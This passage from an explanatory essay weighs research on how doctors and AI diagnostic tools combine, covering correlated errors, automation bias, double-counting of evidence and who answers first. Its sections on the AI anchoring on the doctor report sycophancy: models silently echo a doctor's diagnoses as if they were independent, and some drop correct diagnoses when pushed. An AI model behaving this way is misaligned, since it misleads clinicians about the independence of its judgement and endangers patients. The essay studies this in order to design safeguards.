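Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, more than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The students hadn't copied from each other, and the shared faults that the researchers examined all occurred at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of the problem were inherently harder, or that people share certain misconceptions. They acknowledged that they had tested one small program, so the result might not extend to others. Brilliant,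 Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked wouldn't do much to prevent such failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought their specification was not to blame. Voting still reduced failures considerably, with a single program failing 387 times on average and a group of three failing 131 times. Correlated errors therefore reduced the benefit of a second and third opinion but did not remove it, as in the hypothetical hospital.

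The human and the AI also make the same errors when they rely on the same bad information, such as the triage nurse's "SOB/CHF". A technician and an AI that rely on a faulty temperature sensor will both blame the cooling system. A more accurate AI won't fix this. Someone has to ask the patient again or measure the machine's temperature with a different instrument.

Amoei and colleagues note that a language model trained largely on human medical writing may absorb the same shortcuts that mislead doctors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence that the mistakes look alike. It reports errors in 8.8% of 1,008 written chains of reasoning from 17 models. Among the most common were anchoring and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early), both familiar errors in doctors. But as Amoei and colleagues say, making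 the same kinds of error doesn't prove that doctors and models miss the same cases. A doctor may anchor on the patient's history and a model on whichever finding comes first in the text, so they may go wrong on different patients.

Using several AI models only partly solves the problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. A hospital that wants a third opinion should therefore get it from a different model.

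People's errors overlap too. In the cancer diagnosis experiment of *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Simulated committees of these participants, using majority vote, were right 70.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% if their errors had been independent. An AI's errors therefore don't have to be fully independent of the doctor's for it to be worth consulting, but it does need to do better than the colleague the doctor would otherwise have asked.

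### What the medical data show

The largest direct comparison is fairly encouraging, because doctors and AI often missed different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practice diagnosis. Individual doctors failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the best model failed in 34%. That model listed the right diagnosis in about half of the cases doctors missed, and a doctor listed it in about 30% of the cases the model missed.

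The Max Planck Institute for Human Development made too strong a claim when it wrote in a press statement, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, that the errors of humans and AI "cancel each other out". The published percentages imply that in about 24% of cases the doctor and the best model both missed the diagnosis, so neither could correct the other. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in 17% of cases.

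But doctors and models tended to give different wrong answers. Two models gave the same first diagnosis more often than a doctor and a model did, and the gap was especially wide when both were wrong. Many of the cases that a doctor and a model both missed would therefore have shown up as disagreements.

The AI models caught a smaller share of the missed diagnoses when the human side was stronger. Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine the diagnosis lists of five doctors, and these groups missed the diagnosis in only 22% of cases. The models listed the correct diagnosis in 17% to 32% of those missed cases, presumably because the groups had already got the easier ones right. A hospital that audits its doctors one at a time shouldn't expect the AI to help as much with a case that a whole team has discussed.

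These rates are not a reliable forecast for a real clinic. Editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, and the doctors missed far more of them than doctors usually miss in practice. The models always had to list five diagnoses, while a doctor could enter as few as one, which makes the doctors look worse. The models are also old now. The researchers combined the lists by formula, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe the AI.

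Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that last step in a trial with lung tissue slides, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with an image classifier called PulmoFoundation. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it.

The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those 120 (78%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. The 78% figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 went from right to wrong. Some of those 12 may not be induced errors either, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice will sometimes change their mind anyway. Without the unaided readings, it would have been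 impossible to tell which errors the pathologists had also made without the AI.

In the trial, the pathologists' errors also overlapped strongly with the AI's. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of all readings, but in at least 68% of the readings where the AI was wrong. However, if the AI showed all eight pathologists the same prediction for each case, the 120 readings where it was wrong come from only 15 cases.

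| | Hypothetical hospital | Zöller and colleagues, best model | PulmoFoundation trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrong alone | 9.5% | 49% | 16.8% |
| AI wrong alone | 7.5% | 34% | 2.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.5% | about 24% | at least 1.5% |
| Both wrong if independent | 0.71% | 17% | 0.38% |
| Ratio of the two | 2.1 | 1.4 | at least 4.0 |
| AI right on the human's errors | 84% | 51% | about 90% |

PulmoFoundation has the worst ratio of the three, but it could correct more human errors than the other two because it was so rarely wrong. A limit of 1.2 times the independent rate would have excluded it.

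### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlap can also do harm that the four cells don't show. Suppose the AI diagnoses heart failure mainly from the breathless man's high BNP, which the doctor has already taken into account. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as new evidence, the doctor counts the BNP twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a physician who doesn't realize that the AI has already used the key test results.

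In a later version of that work, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calculate when this makes people worse off than having no AI at all. Their model covers questions with two possible answers. The human and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the amount that each holds is their *capability*. Three other quantities matter:

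- *Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.
- *Awareness* is how far the human allows for that overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
- *Trust* is the weight the human gives the AI, where 1 means no discount and lower values mean that the human discounts it.

Someone with capability τ who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A human with capability 1 is right 76.0% of the time, and an AI with capability 0.3 is right 65.1% of the time. Now let the human use this AI with full trust, and let 80% of the AI's evidence be evidence that the human already has. If the human ignores the overlap and simply adds the two together, the team's accuracy is Φ(r), with

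r = (1 + 0.3) / √(2 × (1 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.3)) = 0.689

This gives 75.5%, half a point worse than the human alone. The last term under the root is the penalty for double-counting. If the shared evidence is misleading, its error is counted twice. With an overlap of 10% instead of 80%, the same AI would raise the human's accuracy to 78.5%, even if the human still ignored the overlap.

The harm and the possible benefit are both small in this example. A human who allowed for the overlap perfectly would reach only 76.2%, because the AI adds little information that the human doesn't already have. Under the model, a person who combines the evidence correctly never does worse with the AI than without it, so the harm comes entirely from how people use the advice.

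Kong and colleagues also work out who does best as the AI improves. For the human in this example, with full trust and no awareness of the overlap, their formulas give these ranges:

| Who does best | Overlap 80% | Overlap 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | AI accuracy below about 71% | never |
| Human with AI | about 71% to 78% | up to about 96% |
| AI alone | above about 78% | above about 96% |

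When overlap is high, the team is worth having only under a narrow range of conditions. A better AI can get a hospital out of the harmful range, but it won't necessarily bring new kinds of evidence. Kong and colleagues show that the expected overlap stays the same if an AI grows by drawing more evidence at random from the same pool. To lower the overlap, the developer has to train the AI on what people tend to miss, or the hospital has to give the AI information that the doctor hasn't used.

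Distrust can also protect people. If the human in the example gave the AI half the weight, the team would be right 76.1% of the time, slightly better than the human alone, because discounting the AI happens to offset the double-counting. Training people to trust the AI more could therefore do harm where overlap is high and the AI is weak.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on existing data from online workers, who answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and trust was about 0.29. At that level of trust, harm would begin at an overlap of about 86%, so the data provide little evidence about whether the harmful range exists in real life. The data do rule out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but they don't show how much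 of it people noticed. Kong and colleagues warn that estimates from online workers may not apply to medicine.

The best-known medical evidence for correlation neglect comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), in the main design 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, some with the AI's prediction, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither.

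The history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions didn't. This fits the idea of overlap, because the history added information the X-ray couldn't show, while the AI's predictions came from the same X-ray the radiologists saw. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had seen themselves. The researchers concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist using AI. An August 2026 revision of the paper has the same conclusions.

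Correlation neglect can't be observed directly, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from how the radiologists' stated probabilities changed. Their evidence for underweighting has more support, since participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with vaguer AI recommendations, also stuck to their own first assessments. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyzes Agarwal and colleagues' data, reports that the answer key came from the average judgment of five expert radiologists. If those experts missed the same cases as the participants, the AI's correct answers on those cases would have counted against it.

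An audit should have doctors write down a probability along with each diagnosis, because the four cells alone can't show whether a doctor is counting the same evidence twice. Kong and colleagues say their method needs only the human's estimate before seeing the AI's, the AI's estimate, the human's estimate with the AI's help, and the correct answer.

### Can a formula rule an AI out?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that if the correlation between two parties' errors is above a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers using each party's confidence can beat the better party. In tests on image recognition, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average from combining their answers, and pairs above it gained almost nothing.

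The threshold is hard to apply to diagnosis because the formula assumes two possible answers and accuracy close to guessing. At the hypothetical hospital's accuracies of 90.5% and 92.5%, it gives a threshold of 8.6, which rules out nothing because a correlation can't exceed 1. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, although Guo, Wu and Yiu put the threshold at 0.8. They acknowledge that the formula is exact only near chance and that the full theory needs more information when the parties are accurate.

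They also extend the threshold to questions with more than two answers, by dividing it by the square root of the number of answers minus one. Zöller and colleagues' cases had 1,610 different correct diagnoses, so even a threshold of 1 would shrink to about 0.025. The errors of their doctors and the best model had a correlation of about 0.3, but combining a single doctor with a single model still beat both. The comparison isn't exact, because Zöller and colleagues combined ranked lists instead of single answers, but 0.3 is far enough above 0.025 to make the extended formula a poor guide for open diagnosis.

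The formula isn't needed to show that a team can beat its better member only if something, such as the members' confidence, helps it tell who is right when they disagree. In the hypothetical hospital, exactly one party is right in 140 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of those. Doctors who always took the AI's answer would be right in 57% of these cases, so they must pick the right side more often than that to do better than the AI alone.

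## Decide who answers first and what the other sees

Giving doctors an accurate AI doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4) as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it. ChatGPT alone scored 92%, though that figure comes from only three runs through the cases.

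The 95% confidence interval for the benefit to doctors ran from 4 percentage points worse to 8 better, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Doctors could earn 15 of the 19 points for listing three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, and the other four for the final diagnosis and next steps. The scores therefore don't show the share of diagnoses that were correct.

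Goh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could train doctors to write better prompts or build good prompts into the software.

### A trial of AI first and AI second

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried the second remedy in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They used the same six cases and scoring, but wrote detailed instructions that took GPT-4 through each case in stages. They also tested whether it matters who answers first. Almost all of the 70 participating doctors were internists.

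In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted the case into the system and read its answer before writing their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. The AI was supposed to offer five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps.

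The system could then draw up a table listing each candidate diagnosis, whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and the main evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw this table right after the AI's answer, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. Doctors in both groups could also discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

| | Average score |
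|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives the AI's own score as 90%, but the results section gives 87%. The median was 89.5%, so the abstract probably rounds the median while the results section reports the average. Both figures come from a sample of 30 AI answers. Neither group of doctors outscored the AI alone, so the trial didn't show complementarity.

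The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of AI-second to 7.6 in favor of AI-first. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Although these parts account for only four of the 19 points, they most affect what happens to a patient.

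After the AI's advice, the AI-second group's scores on the same four points rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Eight of the improved cases went from zero to full marks. Altogether the doctors gained 102 points and lost 13. Eleven of the 12 declines were a single point, which could mean a vaguer diagnosis or a less suitable next test, so they aren't all induced errors.

The trial has three main weaknesses. First, the 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the AI-second group's improvement may come from thinking again. Doctors who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer.

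*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. The trial tested 97 doctors on difficult kidney cases, with a separate group that never saw the AI. In the AI group, the share of answers with the right diagnosis among the top three rose from 25.4% to 57.5% after the doctors saw the AI's suggestions, a gain of 32 points. But the group without AI scored 37.2%, so the AI group finished only 20 points ahead. The doctors in the AI group may have tried less hard at first, or they may just have been weaker, since they had a median of 10 years' experience against 15 in the other group. However, the first answers in Everett and colleagues' trial scored about the same as those of the doctors without ChatGPT in Goh and colleagues' trial.

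The second weakness is that Everett and colleagues randomized whole sessions of up to five doctors instead of individuals, which makes the groups more likely to differ by chance. In the AI-first group, 56% of doctors came from one Boston hospital, compared with 35% of the others. The analysis allowed for differences between doctors and between cases, but not between sessions.

The written cases supplied all the findings, so the trial provides little evidence about errors in gathering information. Everett and colleagues call their results exploratory.

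### Doctors anchor on the AI

Everett and colleagues suspect that an AI's answer persuades doctors more when they see it before forming their own view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had already found signs of this among 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an image classifier's results together with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded their own answers before seeing them.

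The software put a red triangle next to any finding for which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered before seeing the results reported 25% and 40%. This second group hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the AI's results, so its smaller jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The triangle probably caused the rest of the first group's jump.

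Seeing the AI's results first seemed to help when they were right and hurt when they were wrong. These are the radiologists' accuracy rates on findings that experts are least likely to disagree about:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's results first | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

The differences are small and the study had few participants. Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

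Answering first also had a drawback. The eight radiologists who did so changed their answer only 5% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues think people tend to disregard advice that arrives after they have finished an analysis because reopening it takes effort.

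People who answer first aren't always this stubborn. The doctors studied by Bentegeac and colleagues also answered first, and they corrected 85 (48%) of the 178 errors they made when the AI had the right diagnosis. They may have been more willing to change their answers because the cases were hard and their confidence was low. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to include cases where the AI was also right, so the risk when it is wrong could be higher than one in 69. Trials that deliberately show people wrong advice measure that risk better, and the next section covers them.

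Before language models, researchers compared early and late support using programs that list possible diagnoses. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 English family doctors diagnose nine simulated patients by asking for information. One group saw a list before asking anything, drawn only from the patient's background and main complaint. A second group gave a diagnosis first, then saw the other diagnoses they hadn't yet ruled out. Accuracy was 69% with the early list, 65% with the late one and 63% with no list.

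The 4-point difference between the early and late lists could be chance, even though only the early list was significantly better than no list. Kostopoulou and colleagues expected early lists to work better because doctors think of a few causes within seconds and then gather information to test them. They detected no difference in how much information the groups gathered, although the groups may have asked different questions.

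*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (2021) reports a similar experiment with a program called Isabel. The volunteers were 190 medical students and doctors in Canada. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, one group could use the program after hearing the main complaint and the other only once it had all the information. The program made a correct diagnosis more likely whether people used it early or late, although the researchers had predicted that early use would help more.

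Showing a doctor a list of possible diagnoses early is also different from showing a single answer early. Kostopoulou and colleagues' lists had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and always included the right one. A list like that can remind a doctor of a clot without suggesting that a clot is the answer. An AI that puts "heart failure, 90% likely" at the top of the screen could do more harm.

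### The AI anchors on the doctor

In the AI-second group, Everett and colleagues told the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answer. But when they read the transcripts, they noticed that it often seemed to follow the doctor, so it was not giving an independent opinion.

To check, they took 29 AI answers from each group, covering the same two cases, and compared them with the diagnoses that doctors in the AI-second group had given before seeing any AI output. The AI's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time (14 of 29 answers) when it had seen them, and 3% of the time (1 of 29) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small, but the difference for diagnoses is hard to attribute to chance.

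Telling a model to ignore the doctor's diagnosis doesn't remove the diagnosis from the text the model works from. Language models also tend to agree with users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Everett and colleagues link this tendency to a training method in which people rate a model's answers, since raters may favor answers that agree with them.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) distinguish open agreement from silent copying. If the AI replies "I agree, this looks like heart failure", the doctor can suspect flattery. If the AI includes the doctor's diagnoses in a list that it presents as its own analysis, the doctor may mistake this for independent confirmation. This error, called correlation neglect, is hard for the doctor to notice.

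Lopez and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. When the models saw a doctor's list of possible diagnoses that lacked the right one and came with poor next steps, they included the right diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with reasoning off and between 1.7 and 4.4 at the higher reasoning settings. When the doctor's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, but this adds little as a check because the doctor had already thought of it.

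Arguing with the AI afterwards doesn't reliably show who is right either. When a simulated doctor argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. It also accepted the correct diagnosis every time the doctor argued for it, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time.

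A diagnosis attributed to doctors influences models more than the same diagnosis attributed to people without medical training. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models all the findings in a case, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented a wrong one as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbors. On 600 cases in the style of medical exams, the models' average accuracy was 55.8% without advice, 51.5% after the neighbors' opinion, and 29.8% after the clinicians' opinion.

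Giving more weight to clinicians than to neighbors is sensible, and this comparison used only wrong advice, so it measures the harm from trusting doctors but not the benefit. The models were also fairly small, and several did far worse than GPT-5-mini. But a hospital's AI will mostly be given diagnoses by doctors, and a second opinion matters most when the doctor is wrong.

A hospital can use the list of known errors from its records to test whether its own AI anchors on a doctor's diagnosis. It should run each case twice in separate conversations, once with the doctor's wrong diagnosis and once without. If the AI gives the right diagnosis less often when the doctor's is included, it is anchoring on the doctor's diagnosis.

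### Four arrangements

A hospital can arrange the order of answers in four main ways. They differ in whose first answer is independent of the other's.

| Arrangement | Whose independence it protects | Extra time | Errors it can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human first, AI sees the answer | The human's | One to one and a half minutes more than AI first in Everett and colleagues' trial | Errors of reasoning, unless the AI copies them |
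| AI first | The AI's | Probably the least | Causes, questions and tests the human wouldn't have thought of |
| Both blind, then compared | Both | Writing an answer and comparing the two | Human-only errors, if the human is willing to change |
| AI as critic of the human's plan | The human's | Reading the objections | Missing tests, findings that don't fit, unsafe steps |

In the **human-first** arrangement, a doctor types something like "I think this is heart failure, do you agree?" into a chatbot. The doctor has at least thought about the case alone, and the hospital can record that first answer. But the AI is most likely to echo the doctor when an independent view would be most valuable. I expect this arrangement to be better at catching slips in an otherwise sound diagnosis than at catching a wrong starting point.

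**AI first** prevents the doctor from influencing the AI's answer, but lets the AI influence the doctor's. It suits cases where the AI is clearly more accurate than the doctor. That may explain why it did better on final diagnoses and next steps in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI alone outscored unaided doctors by 12 points. With a weaker AI, this influence would lead doctors to adopt more of its errors.

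Going first also lets the AI influence which questions the doctor asks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors with AI help during the consultation had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for unassisted doctors (adjusted figures). But when the AI goes first, nobody records the doctor's unaided diagnosis, so the hospital can't count the errors the AI induced.

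A hospital that has the AI read first should at least label its answers as the AI's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had radiologists review mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. The radiologists corrected the first reader's errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether that reader was a radiologist or an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

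**The blind arrangement** is the only one of the four that keeps both first answers independent. Image classifiers work this way by default, because they take only the picture as input. Bentegeac and colleagues came close to it with a language model by showing doctors a suggestion that couldn't change in response to what they had written. The main risk is that doctors stick to their first answer, as the veterinary radiologists did. Blinding also can't help when the doctor and the AI start from the same misleading information.

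None of these trials compared the blind and AI-first arrangements for a language model. Everett and colleagues' AI-second group doesn't settle the question, because the AI had usually received the doctor's answer before giving its own. The case for the blind arrangement therefore rests on evidence that people and AI each anchor on the other's answer, and on the practical advantage of producing the records an audit needs.

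**A critic** looks for problems in the doctor's plan. Everett and colleagues cite medical software from 1983 that worked this way. The AI has to see the plan, so its opinion can't be independent, but its job is narrower than making a fresh diagnosis. For the breathless man, it might point out that nobody has tested for a clot.

The evidence on critics is indirect. Everett and colleagues' table included criticism of each diagnosis, but they didn't test its separate effect. Lopez and colleagues found that models asked for their own plan often repeated a doctor's harmful suggestions. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 38% of the severely harmful ones in at least one of 20 runs. A model told to look for faults might do better, but a hospital should test that before relying on it. A critic seems most useful after a blind comparison, when the AI's independent answer has already been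 recorded.

Time is probably not a reason to choose one of these arrangements over the other. Fogliato and colleagues' two groups both averaged about 190 seconds per image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of whether using a language model changed how long clinical work took. They found no overall difference, although the interval ran from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Five minutes would matter in a busy emergency department, so it makes sense to reserve the full blind procedure for complaints where the hospital's own records show frequent errors.

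### How to run the blind arrangement

1. Prepare one set of findings for both the doctor and the AI. Take out earlier diagnostic guesses but keep the facts. For the breathless man, "SOB/CHF" becomes "short of breath", while his history of heart failure stays in because it is true and relevant.

2. Have the doctor write down an answer before seeing any AI output. It should include the most likely diagnosis, two or more alternatives, a rough probability for each, and the next test. The software should save this answer with the time and prevent later edits.

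3. Send the findings to the AI in a separate request, without the doctor's answer. This means a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Telling the AI to ignore a diagnosis further up the page is not enough, as Everett and colleagues discovered. The wording shouldn't hint at the answer either, so "What could explain these findings?" is better than "Could this be heart failure?" Ideally the software sends the request automatically while the doctor is writing, which also saves time.

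4. Ask the AI for the same things in the same format as the doctor. Everett and colleagues asked doctors for three next steps and the AI for seven, without telling it to rank them, and then had to assume that its first three were its best.

5. Show both original answers side by side once the doctor's is saved. If a language model prepares the comparison, it should do so in another separate request, and the originals should stay visible. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever a model combines the two opinions. The comparison can also fail to appear at all, as happened in 10% of Everett and colleagues' AI-second cases.

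6. Have the doctor keep or change the diagnosis and give a reason in a sentence. Save the first answer, the AI's answer and the final one. If the two first answers disagree, the hospital's deference rule, which a later section covers, determines what happens next.

7. Only then show the AI the doctor's plan, if the doctor wants criticism of it. The doctor should say how uncertain the plan is. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to a flawed plan brought GPT-5's chance of including the right diagnosis back to about what it was without the plan.

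## Limit both blind acceptance and needless rejection

Once a doctor has seen the AI's answer, the result depends on two rates:

- *r* is how often the human switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and the human was wrong.
- *s* is how often the human switches to the AI's answer when the AI is wrong and the human was right.

Blind acceptance raises s, and needless rejection lowers r. An ideal user of advice would have r = 1 and s = 0. A doctor who always takes the AI's answer has r = 1 and s = 1, and a doctor who ignores it has 0 for both.

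### How the two rates set the team's error

In the hypothetical hospital's audit, the doctor and the AI are both wrong in 1.5% of cases, only the doctor is wrong in 8.0%, and only the AI is wrong in 6.0%. The team's error rate, in percent, is then

1.5 + 8.0(1 − r) + 6.0s

The 1.5 is the shared errors, which switching can't fix. The middle term is the doctor's errors that the AI could have corrected but didn't, and the last term is the induced errors. The formula assumes that nobody changes an answer that both agree on, and that a disagreement never leads to a new test that settles it.

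| r | s | Team error | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5% | Same as the doctors alone |
| 1 | 1 | 7.5% | Same as the AI alone |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.9% | Better than either |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 8.1% | Better than the doctors, worse than the AI |

The team beats the doctors if r is more than 0.75s, and beats the AI if r is more than 0.25 + 0.75s. The 0.75 is the 60 AI-only errors divided by the 80 human-only errors, so a measure that lowers s by 20 percentage points helps the team only if it lowers r by less than 15 points.

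The exchange rate varies by hospital. If an AI-only error did twice as much harm on average as a human-only error, the rate here would be 1.5, and a hospital could justify giving up many more corrections to prevent induced errors. With an AI that is wrong as rarely as the PulmoFoundation slide classifier, the rate is only about 0.05, so making the pathologists more skeptical would probably do harm.

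### How often people give up a right answer

Researchers usually study blind acceptance by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) did this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

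The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with clean advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with clean advice. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, they lowered first-choice accuracy on their own three cases by about 29 points. That drop isn't s, because the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Some doctors presumably gave up a right answer for a wrong one, while others wouldn't have known the answer anyway and only missed the help that the other group got.

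A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, produced larger drops. Twenty-seven radiologists saw what they thought were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

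A later mammogram study included the comparison that Qazi and colleagues lacked. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, while radiologists using the AI found 39%. If the absence of an AI flag caused this drop, it led radiologists to miss at least 45% of the cancers they would have found alone, which suggests an s of roughly 0.45 for missed cancers. The figure is rough because it comes from only 14 mammograms, but it shows that people can follow an AI into an error even when the AI flags nothing.

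*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI that made its own mistakes. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumor cells. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing.

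Of the 560 estimates experts made with the AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, while only 29 changed from wrong to right in line with a correct one. Yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether a laboratory needs the percentage itself or only a pass/fail result.

The 7% also differs from s because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, for example, at most 140 estimates could have gone from right to wrong, and s would be at least 27%. But some of the 38 answers might have changed without any advice, as in the PulmoFoundation trial.

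The experts assessed half the images with a ten-second countdown. They gave up a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting errors were 28 points off with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few instances the difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts moved further toward the AI's estimate when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts moved less, which protects them from bad advice but also keeps them from using good advice.

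### Planted errors measure vulnerability

An experiment with planted errors shows how easily wrong advice misleads people. To estimate the harm from a real tool, a hospital also needs to know how often the tool is wrong when the doctor is right. In the hypothetical hospital, that happens in 6% of cases. Even if s were 0.45, as in the mammogram study, wrong advice would cause errors in only 2.7% of cases. With r at 0.5, the team's error rate would be 8.2%, still better than the doctors' 9.5%.

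Suppose researchers test the same doctors with the same r and s, but make the AI wrong in half of all cases, regardless of whether the doctor is right. The team's error rate would be about 27%. Someone who read only that result would conclude the AI is dangerous, although it would prevent more errors than it causes at this hospital.

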